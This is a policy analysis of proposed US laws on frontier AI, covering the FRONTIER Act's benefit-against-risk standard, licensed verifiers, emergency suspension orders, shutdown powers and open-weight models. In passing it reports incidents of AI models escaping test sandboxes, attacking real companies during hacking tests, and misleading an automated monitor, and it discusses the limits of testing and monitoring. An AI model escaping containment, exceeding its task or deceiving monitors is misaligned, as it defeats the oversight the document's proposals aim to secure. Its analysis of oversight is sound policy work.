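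The bill doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against money. Federal agencies commonly value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess new regulations. At that value, a pandemic that killed a million people would count as a $13 trillion loss, and the $50 billion model would pass as long as its chance of causing one was no more than 1 in 260 a year. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year, regardless of the revenue from the reactor's electricity.

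There is a decent argument for weighing benefits anyway. A fixed limit on risk would hold a model that speeds up the search for new medicines to the same standard as one that writes advertisements, although society has more reason to accept some danger from the first. Keeping a model off the market also leads to deaths if the model would have prevented them. And Congress could hardly choose a single number to suit every kind of catastrophe.

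### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody can measure the probability in the formula. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year, but no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind the bill describes. If one expert puts the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar loss at 0.01 percent, the expected loss is $100 million, and the model passes with one five-hundredth of the allowed loss. If another expert puts the chance at 10 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion, and the model fails. No test available today could show which expert is right.

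The benefits are also guesses, and the developer has both the best information about them and the strongest reason to overestimate them. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, so company profits might count, as might savings to customers. It also does not set a baseline for measuring benefits. If last year's model already provides most of the $50 billion, arguably only the difference should count for the new one.

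The people who benefit may not be the people at risk. A model's owners and customers collect most of its benefits, while a pandemic could kill people who have never used it. The standard adds everything together, so a large enough gain for one group can justify a danger to another that never agreed to it. (Economists have the same argument about cost-benefit analysis generally, but most regulations do not involve a risk of mass death.)

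When a model's benefits are weighed against its risks, all of the benefits seem to count, but only catastrophic risks count against it. Fraud, discrimination and lost jobs don't count, however large the total. Neither does the risk that a model will supply information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form.

The most practical weakness is that a developer can pass while neglecting a cheap precaution. Suppose spending $10 million on better safeguards would halve the $50 billion model's expected loss of $1 billion. The safeguards would prevent fifty times their cost in expected harm, but the model passes without them. A duty to take reasonable care would address this, because a court would look at the precaution the developer skipped. The bill's standard should at least require precautions that cost much less than the harm they would be expected to prevent.

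The standard applies to one model at a time. If five companies each ran a model with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of disaster, the public would face a combined risk of about 0.5 percent a year, which no one would have assessed.

### Standards set by the government

On 16 September 2026, twenty advocacy organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for stricter rules. They wanted the government, not AI companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also wanted compulsory independent audits, and evaluations before a company deploys a model publicly or in-house. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, to the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies. They pointed to that summer's incidents and argued that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

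A government standard could be specific. For example, an agency could forbid a company from running an autonomous hacking test on an internet-connected machine unless a person was watching live. An inspector can check whether a company obeys that rule without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A rule like this would have applied to Anthropic's break-ins, where someone had left the connection open by mistake.

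However, specific rules quickly become outdated. A rule about internet connections wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's model, which found its own way out of its sandbox. Officials also know less about the newest models than the companies do, and a developer that has complied with every rule may stop looking for dangers the rules don't cover.

The FRONTIER Act falls in between. Congress would set the general standard, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and their assessment. The private verifiers would propose the tests and measurements. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that signed the September letter, also supports the bill, so the two approaches are less opposed than they might look. How closely the bill matches the letter's demands will depend largely on how much the Under Secretary includes in the minimum requirements.

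The SAFE AI Act's sponsors use language closer to the letter's. In the November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs complains that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of tests, and Maloy promises "an outside set of eyes". Their bill would create federal safety requirements, but the sponsors' phrases could describe several quite different systems of oversight.

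### Checking the plan and checking compliance with it

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside check. Suppose a company's framework promises to test every model before release to see whether it could help someone make or use biological weapons. A compliance auditor would check whether the company ran the tests. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would also judge whether the tests were sound and whether the company's precautions were strong enough given the results.

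| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker decides | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the framework and the company's practices meet the benefit-against-risk standard |
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Who may do the work | Any competent third party | Only a body with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
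| First deadline | One year after the bill becomes law, or 90 days after a company becomes large, whichever is later | One year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence, or 90 days after a company becomes very large, whichever is later |
| Limits on access | The company may ban copying and note-taking | Only "reasonable" protocols, narrowly tailored to protect confidential business information |

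The audit closely follows the one in Illinois, including its rules on conflicts of interest and publication. A developer would have to hire its auditor by the date its first framework is due, so the first audit may cover very little conduct.

Only IVOs apply the benefit-against-risk standard, and only very large developers need an IVO, so a developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years would be too small to face the standard.

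The IVO's work would be more demanding. It would cover models that a company uses only in-house, and the company would have to provide unredacted records, staff and systems on request. Any material limit on that access would have to appear in the IVO's report, which gives a company a reason not to be difficult. After each regular assessment, the process would run like this:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer cannot soften it first. The report lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
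2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done about the recommendations or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

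If an IVO later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because a model has shown a new ability, it would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

Section 5 of the bill, which governs these assessments, doesn't itself require the developer to fix the problem. The developer would face penalties for denying access or failing to respond, but it could describe a plan that the IVO considers inadequate, pass that opinion on to the Under Secretary, and carry on. The Under Secretary's rules must include provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a strong rule there could create the missing requirement. Otherwise the government's main recourse would be an emergency order, which requires an imminent danger. An IVO that found such a danger would have to refer it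 to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

### Licensing the verifiers

An organisation that wanted to become an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would have to describe its tests and measurements, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check corrections, and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, could advise on these decisions.

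Few organisations know enough about biology, hacking and AI behaviour to assess all three, so the bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of the work to specialists. They would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO would remain responsible for the whole report, including any mistakes the specialists made.

The Under Secretary would write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules, which would have to make IVOs report where their money comes from and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. Oddly, the bill itself forbids tying the fee to the result in the simpler compliance audit but not in the IVO's assessment. The Under Secretary would probably add such a ban, but Congress could make it certain by adding one sentence to the bill.

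An IVO could lose its licence for misleading the government about its methods, failing to follow its plan, losing its independence or letting its methods become obsolete. It could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This exception gives IVOs a reason to report weaknesses, though it might also lead them to recommend unnecessary corrections.

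The threat of losing a licence matters a great deal because the bill removes most of the other threats an IVO would face. If an assessed model caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO for the loss unless its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to *What They’re Saying* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That is hard to reconcile with near-total immunity. The bill probably grants the immunity because few organisations would vouch for a model if one mistake could leave them liable for a trillion dollars.

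The official who grants and revokes licences would hold a great deal of power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint this Under Secretary, whereas the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The essay treats the difference as a quirk of drafting, because the June draft gave most of these duties to the director of CAISI, whom the Secretary also appoints, and the July bill never mentions CAISI. Senate confirmation would still be a sensible addition, because it would give senators a chance to object if an administration friendly to one developer chose an official who would license only lenient verifiers.

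The system would also take time to start. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence followed six months later, in mid-2028, the largest developers would have until mid-2029 to hire an IVO. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, and if no applicant qualified, these developers would never have to hire one.

### When a company pays its own checker

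Under the July text, the developer chooses its IVO and, presumably, pays it. Even an honest auditor can give a valuable client the benefit of the doubt, and this arrangement has gone badly in other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of Enron, an energy company that was paying it tens of millions of dollars a year for auditing and consulting.

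AI verifiers could depend even more on their clients than accountants do. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. An IVO with two of them as clients would lose about half its income if one left, and Section 5 has no rule on when a developer may switch to another IVO. An applicant would also have to prove that it was independent of the AI industry while planning to earn most of its income from that industry.

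The bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes, to report to Congress every year. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand, look for threats to their independence, and recommend changes. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this as a sign that the drafters remember the lessons of finance. The report could give Congress useful warning of problems, but it cannot make a timid verifier bolder, and Congress might take years to act on it.

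The revisions that Trahan proposed on 19 November address the problem more directly. They would change how evaluators get their assignments and guarantee them access to the companies they evaluate. An IVO would no longer have to please the company to keep its job if an official picked it and the developer could not refuse. But a developer allowed to choose from a shortlist could still avoid the IVO with the toughest reputation.

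Good evidence supports assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned some factories an auditor at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The same approach would suit a market with five customers, since each developer could pay a fee into a federal fund and the Under Secretary could assign and pay the IVOs.

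The experiment's repeat readings would be hard to copy, because the probability of a catastrophe can't be measured again the way a chimney's emissions can. Guaranteed access partly makes up for this, because another team with the same records and models can at least repeat the first team's tests.

### How far can anyone trust the tests?

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that it will never do something dangerous. Under a rough statistical rule, a tester who runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million tasks would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the model's real work, which is usually impossible to guarantee.

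Rare failures matter because developers run their models so many times. Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests found three break-ins among about 141,000 runs. A verifier that ran the same tests 10,000 times could easily have seen no break-ins and given a favourable report in good faith.

An IVO could also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, as testers do, to look for signs of bad intentions. But even reasoning that looks honest can mislead, as it did when an automated monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that the real internet was a simulation.

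The Institute for Security and Technology finds no accepted way to measure the risk of loss of control or of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Methods for measuring the risks from hacking and from chemical and biological weapons are more developed, but experts haven't agreed on those either. Two competent IVOs could therefore study the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

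The benefit-against-risk standard therefore looks too precise for the evidence that will be available. An IVO can find out with some confidence whether a company guards its model weights, logs what its models do, investigates odd behaviour and has staff with the authority to delay a release. The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements for assessments to make IVOs report on those things separately, because a single verdict that benefits outweigh risks would not show how much of it was guesswork.

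### Government testers or private verifiers?

The main alternative is for the government to do the testing itself. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above the computing threshold to take part before releasing a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would not have to reach a particular score. Under the Senate text, the programme's purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later regulation.

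Government testers do not depend on AI developers for business. They can also use classified information that a private firm might never see, such as what intelligence agencies know about a foreign weapons programme. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too much work, as with the firms that check the security of cloud services sold to federal agencies, and that this reason is weak when there are about five developers. It thinks government assessment could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, though the workload could grow as companies produce more versions of their models.

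Supporters of private verification expect a market to keep up with the technology better than an agency can. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that verifiers would make the law "adaptive in a way static rules never could". A verifier could adopt a better test next month if its plan allowed it, while an agency might have to write a new rule. Several verifiers using different methods might also catch problems that a single government laboratory missed.

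But competition improves a product when the buyer wants quality, and a developer choosing an IVO may want a quick, favorable report. The argument therefore depends heavily on who chooses the IVO. IVOs assigned by an official have to compete for that official's confidence, but if developers choose them, the market might reward leniency until a disaster exposes it.

Government testing also has an incentive problem. The department running the tests might also be trying to promote American AI abroad, or its officials might dislike a particular company. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, praised the FRONTIER Act's third-party evaluation as a way to build expertise beyond "exec branch scrambles", which fairly describes how officials handled Anthropic's models in June. Private verifiers would at least create a record that a company or a court could compare with the government's claims.

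People who distrust regulation have reasons to dislike both systems. The Cato Institute, which generally favours light rules, lists building state capacity for AI research and safety among the main effects of the June draft. Licensed verifiers would still answer to the state, because an official would decide who got a licence, approve their methods and be able to put them out of business. People who fear political interference with a government laboratory have similar reason to worry about licensed verifiers. The cost objection is weaker, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can easily pay for an assessment.

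A mix of government testing and IVO review looks best on present evidence. CAISI or another agency could run the tests that require secret information, such as those for weapons, and assigned IVOs could examine how each company runs its safety work. Each could also notice when the other was too lenient.

### OpenAI's blueprint

In early June 2026, OpenAI proposed a mix of independent audits and government evaluations in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their safety frameworks. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI-certified assessors would also periodically examine companies' security, in-house use of models and progress towards recursive self-improvement.

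CAISI could recommend precautions but not block a release. The law would give it a deadline, and if it missed that deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wanted to avoid a single gatekeeper and to let companies keep improving models through frequent releases.

In its markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology called this the point where "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory". A developer that disagreed with CAISI could publish the findings, explain its response and release the model anyway. Embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits might be enough protection against moderate dangers, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes the problem worse because the busier CAISI is, the more likely a model is to be released without a completed evaluation. The institute suggests replacing automatic permission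 with a time-limited extension. That would be a fair compromise, as a company would still know its maximum wait.

The institute also doubts that there are enough qualified auditors and recommends rotating them and having someone other than the developer choose them. It worries even more about who designs the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on measurements they supply. If companies shape the benchmark for what counts as dangerous, a law that looks neutral can still favour the industry. CAISI needs the companies' help because most of the expertise is in their laboratories, but it could publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decision itself.

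The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, since IVOs would propose their own methods and hire from the same small pool of experts. It handles missed work differently, because a very large developer would have to keep an IVO continuously and no clause excuses the developer when an assessment runs late. But the bill doesn't require a finished assessment before a release. A company could release a new model in February and wait until the next regular report, perhaps in June, for its IVO's findings.

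## Could the government stop a model?

No federal statute clearly lets officials stop an AI model for being dangerous, but most of the main proposals would create some power to do so. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and then for renewable periods of 90 days, if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Other proposals would let officials act earlier, by blocking a release or banning a whole class of AI. These powers work best while a developer still controls its model, and none could do much about one whose weights are already public.

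### Orders to correct a problem

The mildest power is the corrective order, which would require a company to fix a problem but wouldn't take its model away. On 19 November, Trahan proposed revising the FRONTIER Act to add these orders. They would fill a gap in the July bill, which might let a company ignore weaknesses that its independent verification organisation (IVO) reports.

Repairing a weak safeguard costs a company much less than shutting down a model, so officials could reasonably order a repair earlier and on less evidence. The order would need a deadline and a way for the company to appeal. Officials would also need a plan for problems that nobody knows how to fix, such as a model that sometimes ignores the limits of its task.

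After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed to add more specific language on containing models and to hold a committee markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A containment rule could apply to every test from the start, whereas officials can issue a corrective order only after they notice a problem.

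### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the text that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or in-house use. This power would cover all frontier developers, including those too small to need an IVO.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first notify the company and give it a chance to fix the problem and argue its case, but the bill sets no minimum time for this. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing and soon afterwards give the company a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order lasts 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue a second one on the same facts.

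A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. This gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but can ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists this consultation among the Under Secretary's many tasks.

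Each order must describe the conduct that creates the danger, the restrictions, the timetable for complying and the conditions for lifting the order. If a known fix would end the danger, the order must describe that too. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets the conditions or the danger passes. A company that thinks this has happened can apply for release and is entitled to an answer within 14 days.

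A company can ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order. The Secretary must then hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The government therefore has the burden of proof, but the Commerce Department also decides the case, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

Until there is a final order, a company can challenge a provisional one in court only on narrow constitutional grounds. After that, it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn the final order if it is "arbitrary" or otherwise unlawful. To decide whether the order is arbitrary, the court considers whether the Secretary weighed the evidence and gave sensible reasons, not whether it would have made the same decision. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspends it.

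An emergency order could apply only to certain users, certain uses or versions without a particular safeguard, rather than shut a model down completely. But an order aimed at some users can end up affecting all of them. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, Roll Call reported, so it cut off everyone. An order under Section 8 that applied to "particular persons" could easily have the same effect.

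### One case, day by day

Suppose a very large developer sells access to a chatbot, and its IVO finds that requests phrased a certain way get the chatbot to help people make a biological weapon. People are already sharing the trick online. The IVO concludes that the risk is imminent, which starts the procedure below. The Secretary gives the developer two days to fix the problem, but the fix fails.

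| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO concludes that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The IVO refers the case to the Secretary at the end of the 72 hours allowed; the Secretary notifies the developer |
| 5 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and the developer has to withdraw the chatbot |
| 8 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
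| 15 | The developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day |
| 45 | The Secretary upholds the order on the last day for a decision |
| 48 | The Secretary issues and publishes a final order; the developer sues |
| 50 | The provisional order would have lapsed on this day if there had been no final order |
| 58 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 138 | The final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |

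The chatbot stays on sale for five days after the IVO reaches its conclusion. Some of this delay is avoidable, because the IVO must refer the case "as soon as practicable" and the Secretary could have skipped the notice. The developer then loses the model for 133 days, and for the first 43 of them it has almost no access to a court. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers fine-tuned and other modified versions of the model, as well as new models trained largely on its answers.

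The weak point comes at the end of the hearing, when the Secretary has only five days, from day 45 to day 50, to turn the provisional order into a final one. If the department were still deliberating on day 50, the provisional order would lapse. The Secretary could not issue a final order without a provisional one in force, and could not issue a new provisional order without new facts. The developer could then put the chatbot back on sale with the trick still working. Congress could prevent this by letting a judge extend the provisional order briefly while the department finishes.

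### Closing off the other federal routes

Under Section 8, no federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. A company could ask a court to block any other action taken for that reason. This would protect companies from actions like those in June, when officials used export law to get models off the market.

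The protection is limited because it depends on the government's reason for acting. An official could say that the aim was to keep a hacking tool away from foreign buyers, and argue that export law still applied. A court could examine whether that was the real reason, since the clause covers any action based "in substantial part" on the forbidden ground, but the case would take time. The clause would help even less against informal pressure, because a company that agrees to a request has little basis for a lawsuit. OpenAI, for example, limited the release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to.

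The clause would also prevent any other law from authorising a shutdown on these grounds unless that law expressly referred to Section 8. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act without adding that reference, the FRONTIER Act could largely disable the shutdown power created by the AI Kill Switch Act.

### A shutdown order from Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that companies have this ability. Combining the two makes sense because an order is useless if the company can't carry it out. Shutting down a model can be hard because it may be running on thousands of machines, some belonging to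 other firms, and an agent may have started copies of itself or programs that keep working after the original stops.

The department could act in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Baeza Garcia (2026) notes in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the department could sometimes restrict a model instead of ordering a full shutdown. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

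Lieu's bill is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in one important way. As Roll Call describes it, a loss of control alone can be enough for the government to act, whereas Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires a catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met that higher standard, since the model was hacking a company and not a power grid. It is hard to tell how often the department could act, because so much depends on the agency's rules. If the rules counted every case in which a model exceeded its instructions, officials would have grounds to intervene almost every week.

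### Blocking a release

The senators negotiating in September wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it judged unsafe. According to the Reuters report that Stan summarises, a developer could challenge the decision in federal court. None of the reported terms required the danger to be imminent. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

Power over releases lets the government address some dangers earlier than an emergency order does but, like the voluntary reviews, it can miss what happens during a company's own testing. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act at least covers development and in-house use.

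The details would also decide whether this amounted to licensing. In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards and starts selling them, and regulators can order a recall if they find a defect. A drug company has to wait for the Food and Drug Administration to approve a new medicine. If the senators' proposal let officials step in only when something looked wrong, it would resemble the system for cars. If every developer had to wait for a decision, it would in effect be licensing, which Trump's June order took care to avoid. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would explicitly make developers wait.

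Democrats seem likely to keep some form of government testing under consideration. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Her views will matter more in January, when her party takes control of the committee.

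### No testing, no release

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless its developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing programme. This rule would cover every model above the computing threshold, so officials would not have to find a danger first. But a model could be deployed whatever its test results, as long as its developer took part and handed over what the department requested, which could include the model's code, training data and weights.

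The U.S. Senate text gives the department 90 days to set up the programme. The programme would run standardised, classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include a loss of control, a foreign enemy turning the system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators. They also include significant damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market, although a laboratory can hardly measure a model's future effect on employment.

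Testers would attack the models with techniques at least as good as those they expect from real attackers, including sophisticated criminals and spies. Where feasible, they would add independent assessments and blind evaluations. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks, and the programme would recommend ways to contain a dangerous system.

The bill defines loss of control so broadly that a system qualifies if it behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Anthropic's models clearly met this definition when they attacked real companies during tests, but a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500 also meets it. This breadth does little harm here because the definition only determines what the testers study, but it would make the definition a bad trigger for a shutdown order.

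Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and propose automated monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing. It could also suggest a new agency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Setting it up could take 90 days, so the first plan might be based on only nine months of testing.

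The programme would also have to judge whether the systems it tests could become superintelligent or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization". The bill does not authorise the government to take over a company, so Congress would first have to pass another law, and do so quickly.

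MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but identifies a significant omission. The institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival, notes that developers would not have to disclose anything before they began training a model or used it in-house. The duty to participate seems to begin when a company prepares a training run, so the department could ask about an unfinished model if it knew the model existed. But nothing in the bill requires the company to tell the department about it.

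### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest, outlawing superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development. The government would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, and the ban would not expire after 90 days. A company could still argue that its system didn't fit the bill's definition.

The sponsors extended the ban to systems with certain "precursor" traits. This makes sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as they fear, because a ban on finished superintelligence alone would take effect only once inspectors faced a system more capable than they were. But precursors are, almost by definition, abilities that weaker systems have too. S. 2938, for example, lists working autonomously for long stretches among the characteristics of superintelligence, and AI agents that write software already do this. The problem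 raised in Reason, that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers models already in use, is therefore hard to fix by redrafting, because the list has to include traits that appear early enough to give a warning, and some useful products will have them.

The ban would also apply only in the United States. MIRI raises the same problem with S. 2938, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone and that the permanent plan should cover international agreements. The problem is worse for a ban, because companies in other countries could continue the work that American companies had to stop.

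### Stopping the wrong model

If the government can stop a model before anyone is hurt, it will sometimes stop a safe one. Suppose one model in 200 is dangerous, and the government's tests catch nine out of ten dangerous models but wrongly flag 5 percent of safe ones. If officials tested 200 models and stopped every one they flagged, they would stop about ten safe models and probably the dangerous one, so roughly ten out of eleven orders to stop a model would be mistakes.

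That could still be worthwhile. If each model brings $50 billion of benefits a year, pausing ten safe ones for 45 days costs about $62 billion. Preventing a trillion-dollar disaster that was sure to happen would be worth many times that. But if the dangerous model had only a 5 percent chance of causing the disaster, the tests would prevent about $45 billion in expected losses, and the pauses would cost more than they saved. The cost would be lower if customers could switch to another model for a few weeks. These numbers are invented, and real officials would have to guess at them too, but the example shows why a short, cheap pause is easier to defend on weak evidence than a long one.

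Requiring approval before release can also cause harmful delays. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster may lose their job, but few people will notice if an official's requests for more tests delay a useful product, such as a medicine, by a year. Large companies can wait for approval more easily than new ones, which often lack the money. A developer may also release many versions in a year, so a month-long review could hold up urgent repairs to a model's safeguards.

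Officials with the power to act often wait too long. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Five months after the first crash, a second killed 157 people. A Commerce Secretary would face even more pressure not to act, since suspending a leading AI model could move the stock market. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" in the July announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, but using such a power would be much harder than supporting it in a press release.

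The risk of political abuse is the best argument against the FRONTIER Act's version of this power. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company whose chief executive had criticised the president could issue a provisional order without publishing it, and keep the company from going before a judge for up to 45 days. The bill preserves claims that Section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act violates the Constitution, but it doesn't clearly preserve a claim that a particular order was punishment for the company's speech. Courts are, however, reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

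Under the bill, Congress would also see the order within three days, the Secretary would have to show evidence at the hearing, and every final order would become public, at least in redacted form. These protections are much better than the ones companies had in June. But in 45 days a competitor could win many of the company's customers. Congress should let a judge suspend a provisional order within a few days if the company shows that the Secretary probably acted in bad faith. This would hardly slow the government down in a real emergency.

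### Does "imminent" come too late?

"Imminent" ordinarily means about to happen. If that is the test, Section 8 would cover the chatbot in the imagined case but not a danger that builds over months. For example, a company might use each model to build a better one while its staff understood less and less of the process. By the time an official could say that a disaster was days away, the company might no longer be able to stop the process.

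The bill defines "imminent" much more loosely than the word suggests. The definition covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this could let the Secretary act as soon as the risk existed, even if the disaster was years away. That would largely solve the problem of slow dangers, but it would also make "imminent" almost meaningless and give the Secretary power over many models that the public uses every day.

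A court might not accept the literal reading. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply a broad legal definition of "chemical weapon" to a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's door and mailbox, partly because people would not ordinarily call those chemicals weapons. A developer could argue that "imminent" should also be read in its ordinary sense, and officials would not know whether a court agreed until they tried to use the power.

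Even the loose reading excludes some gradual harm, because a catastrophic risk has to involve a single incident. For example, the definition would not cover a model that contributed to 20 deaths in each of a hundred separate incidents.

Corrective orders would be better than emergency orders for dangers that build slowly. An official could require a company to slow down its automated research or put more people in charge of it, without claiming that a catastrophe was close. Requiring companies to tell the government before they train a model or use it in-house, as MIRI wants, would help officials notice the danger in time.

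### Models whose weights are public

An order can stop a closed model because the developer runs it or controls who does. Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies, which would still work if the developer turned off its own machines.

An order under Section 8 covers modified versions of the model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. It doesn't bind a stranger who downloaded the weights last month and runs them alone. In most cases the Secretary couldn't issue a separate order against that person either, because someone who has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer.

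An order could still make the developer take down its own copies and stop it from publishing an improved version. A website that kept offering the weights after learning of the order might count as acting together with the developer, though it could argue that it was acting independently. Because the largest models need expensive hardware, many users rent it from cloud companies, and Congress could add a power to make those companies stop running a named model. These measures would make the model harder to get and use, but they would not stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group that already had a copy.

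For open-weight models, the decision that matters comes before release, because a mistake with published weights is permanent, while one with a closed model may be reversible in an afternoon. This is the strongest argument for some kind of prior approval. Under S. 2938, a developer would have to join the testing programme before publishing the weights, but could go ahead even if the tests went badly. Congress could require approval only for publishing the weights of the most capable models, which would spare most developers the delays of a general licensing system.

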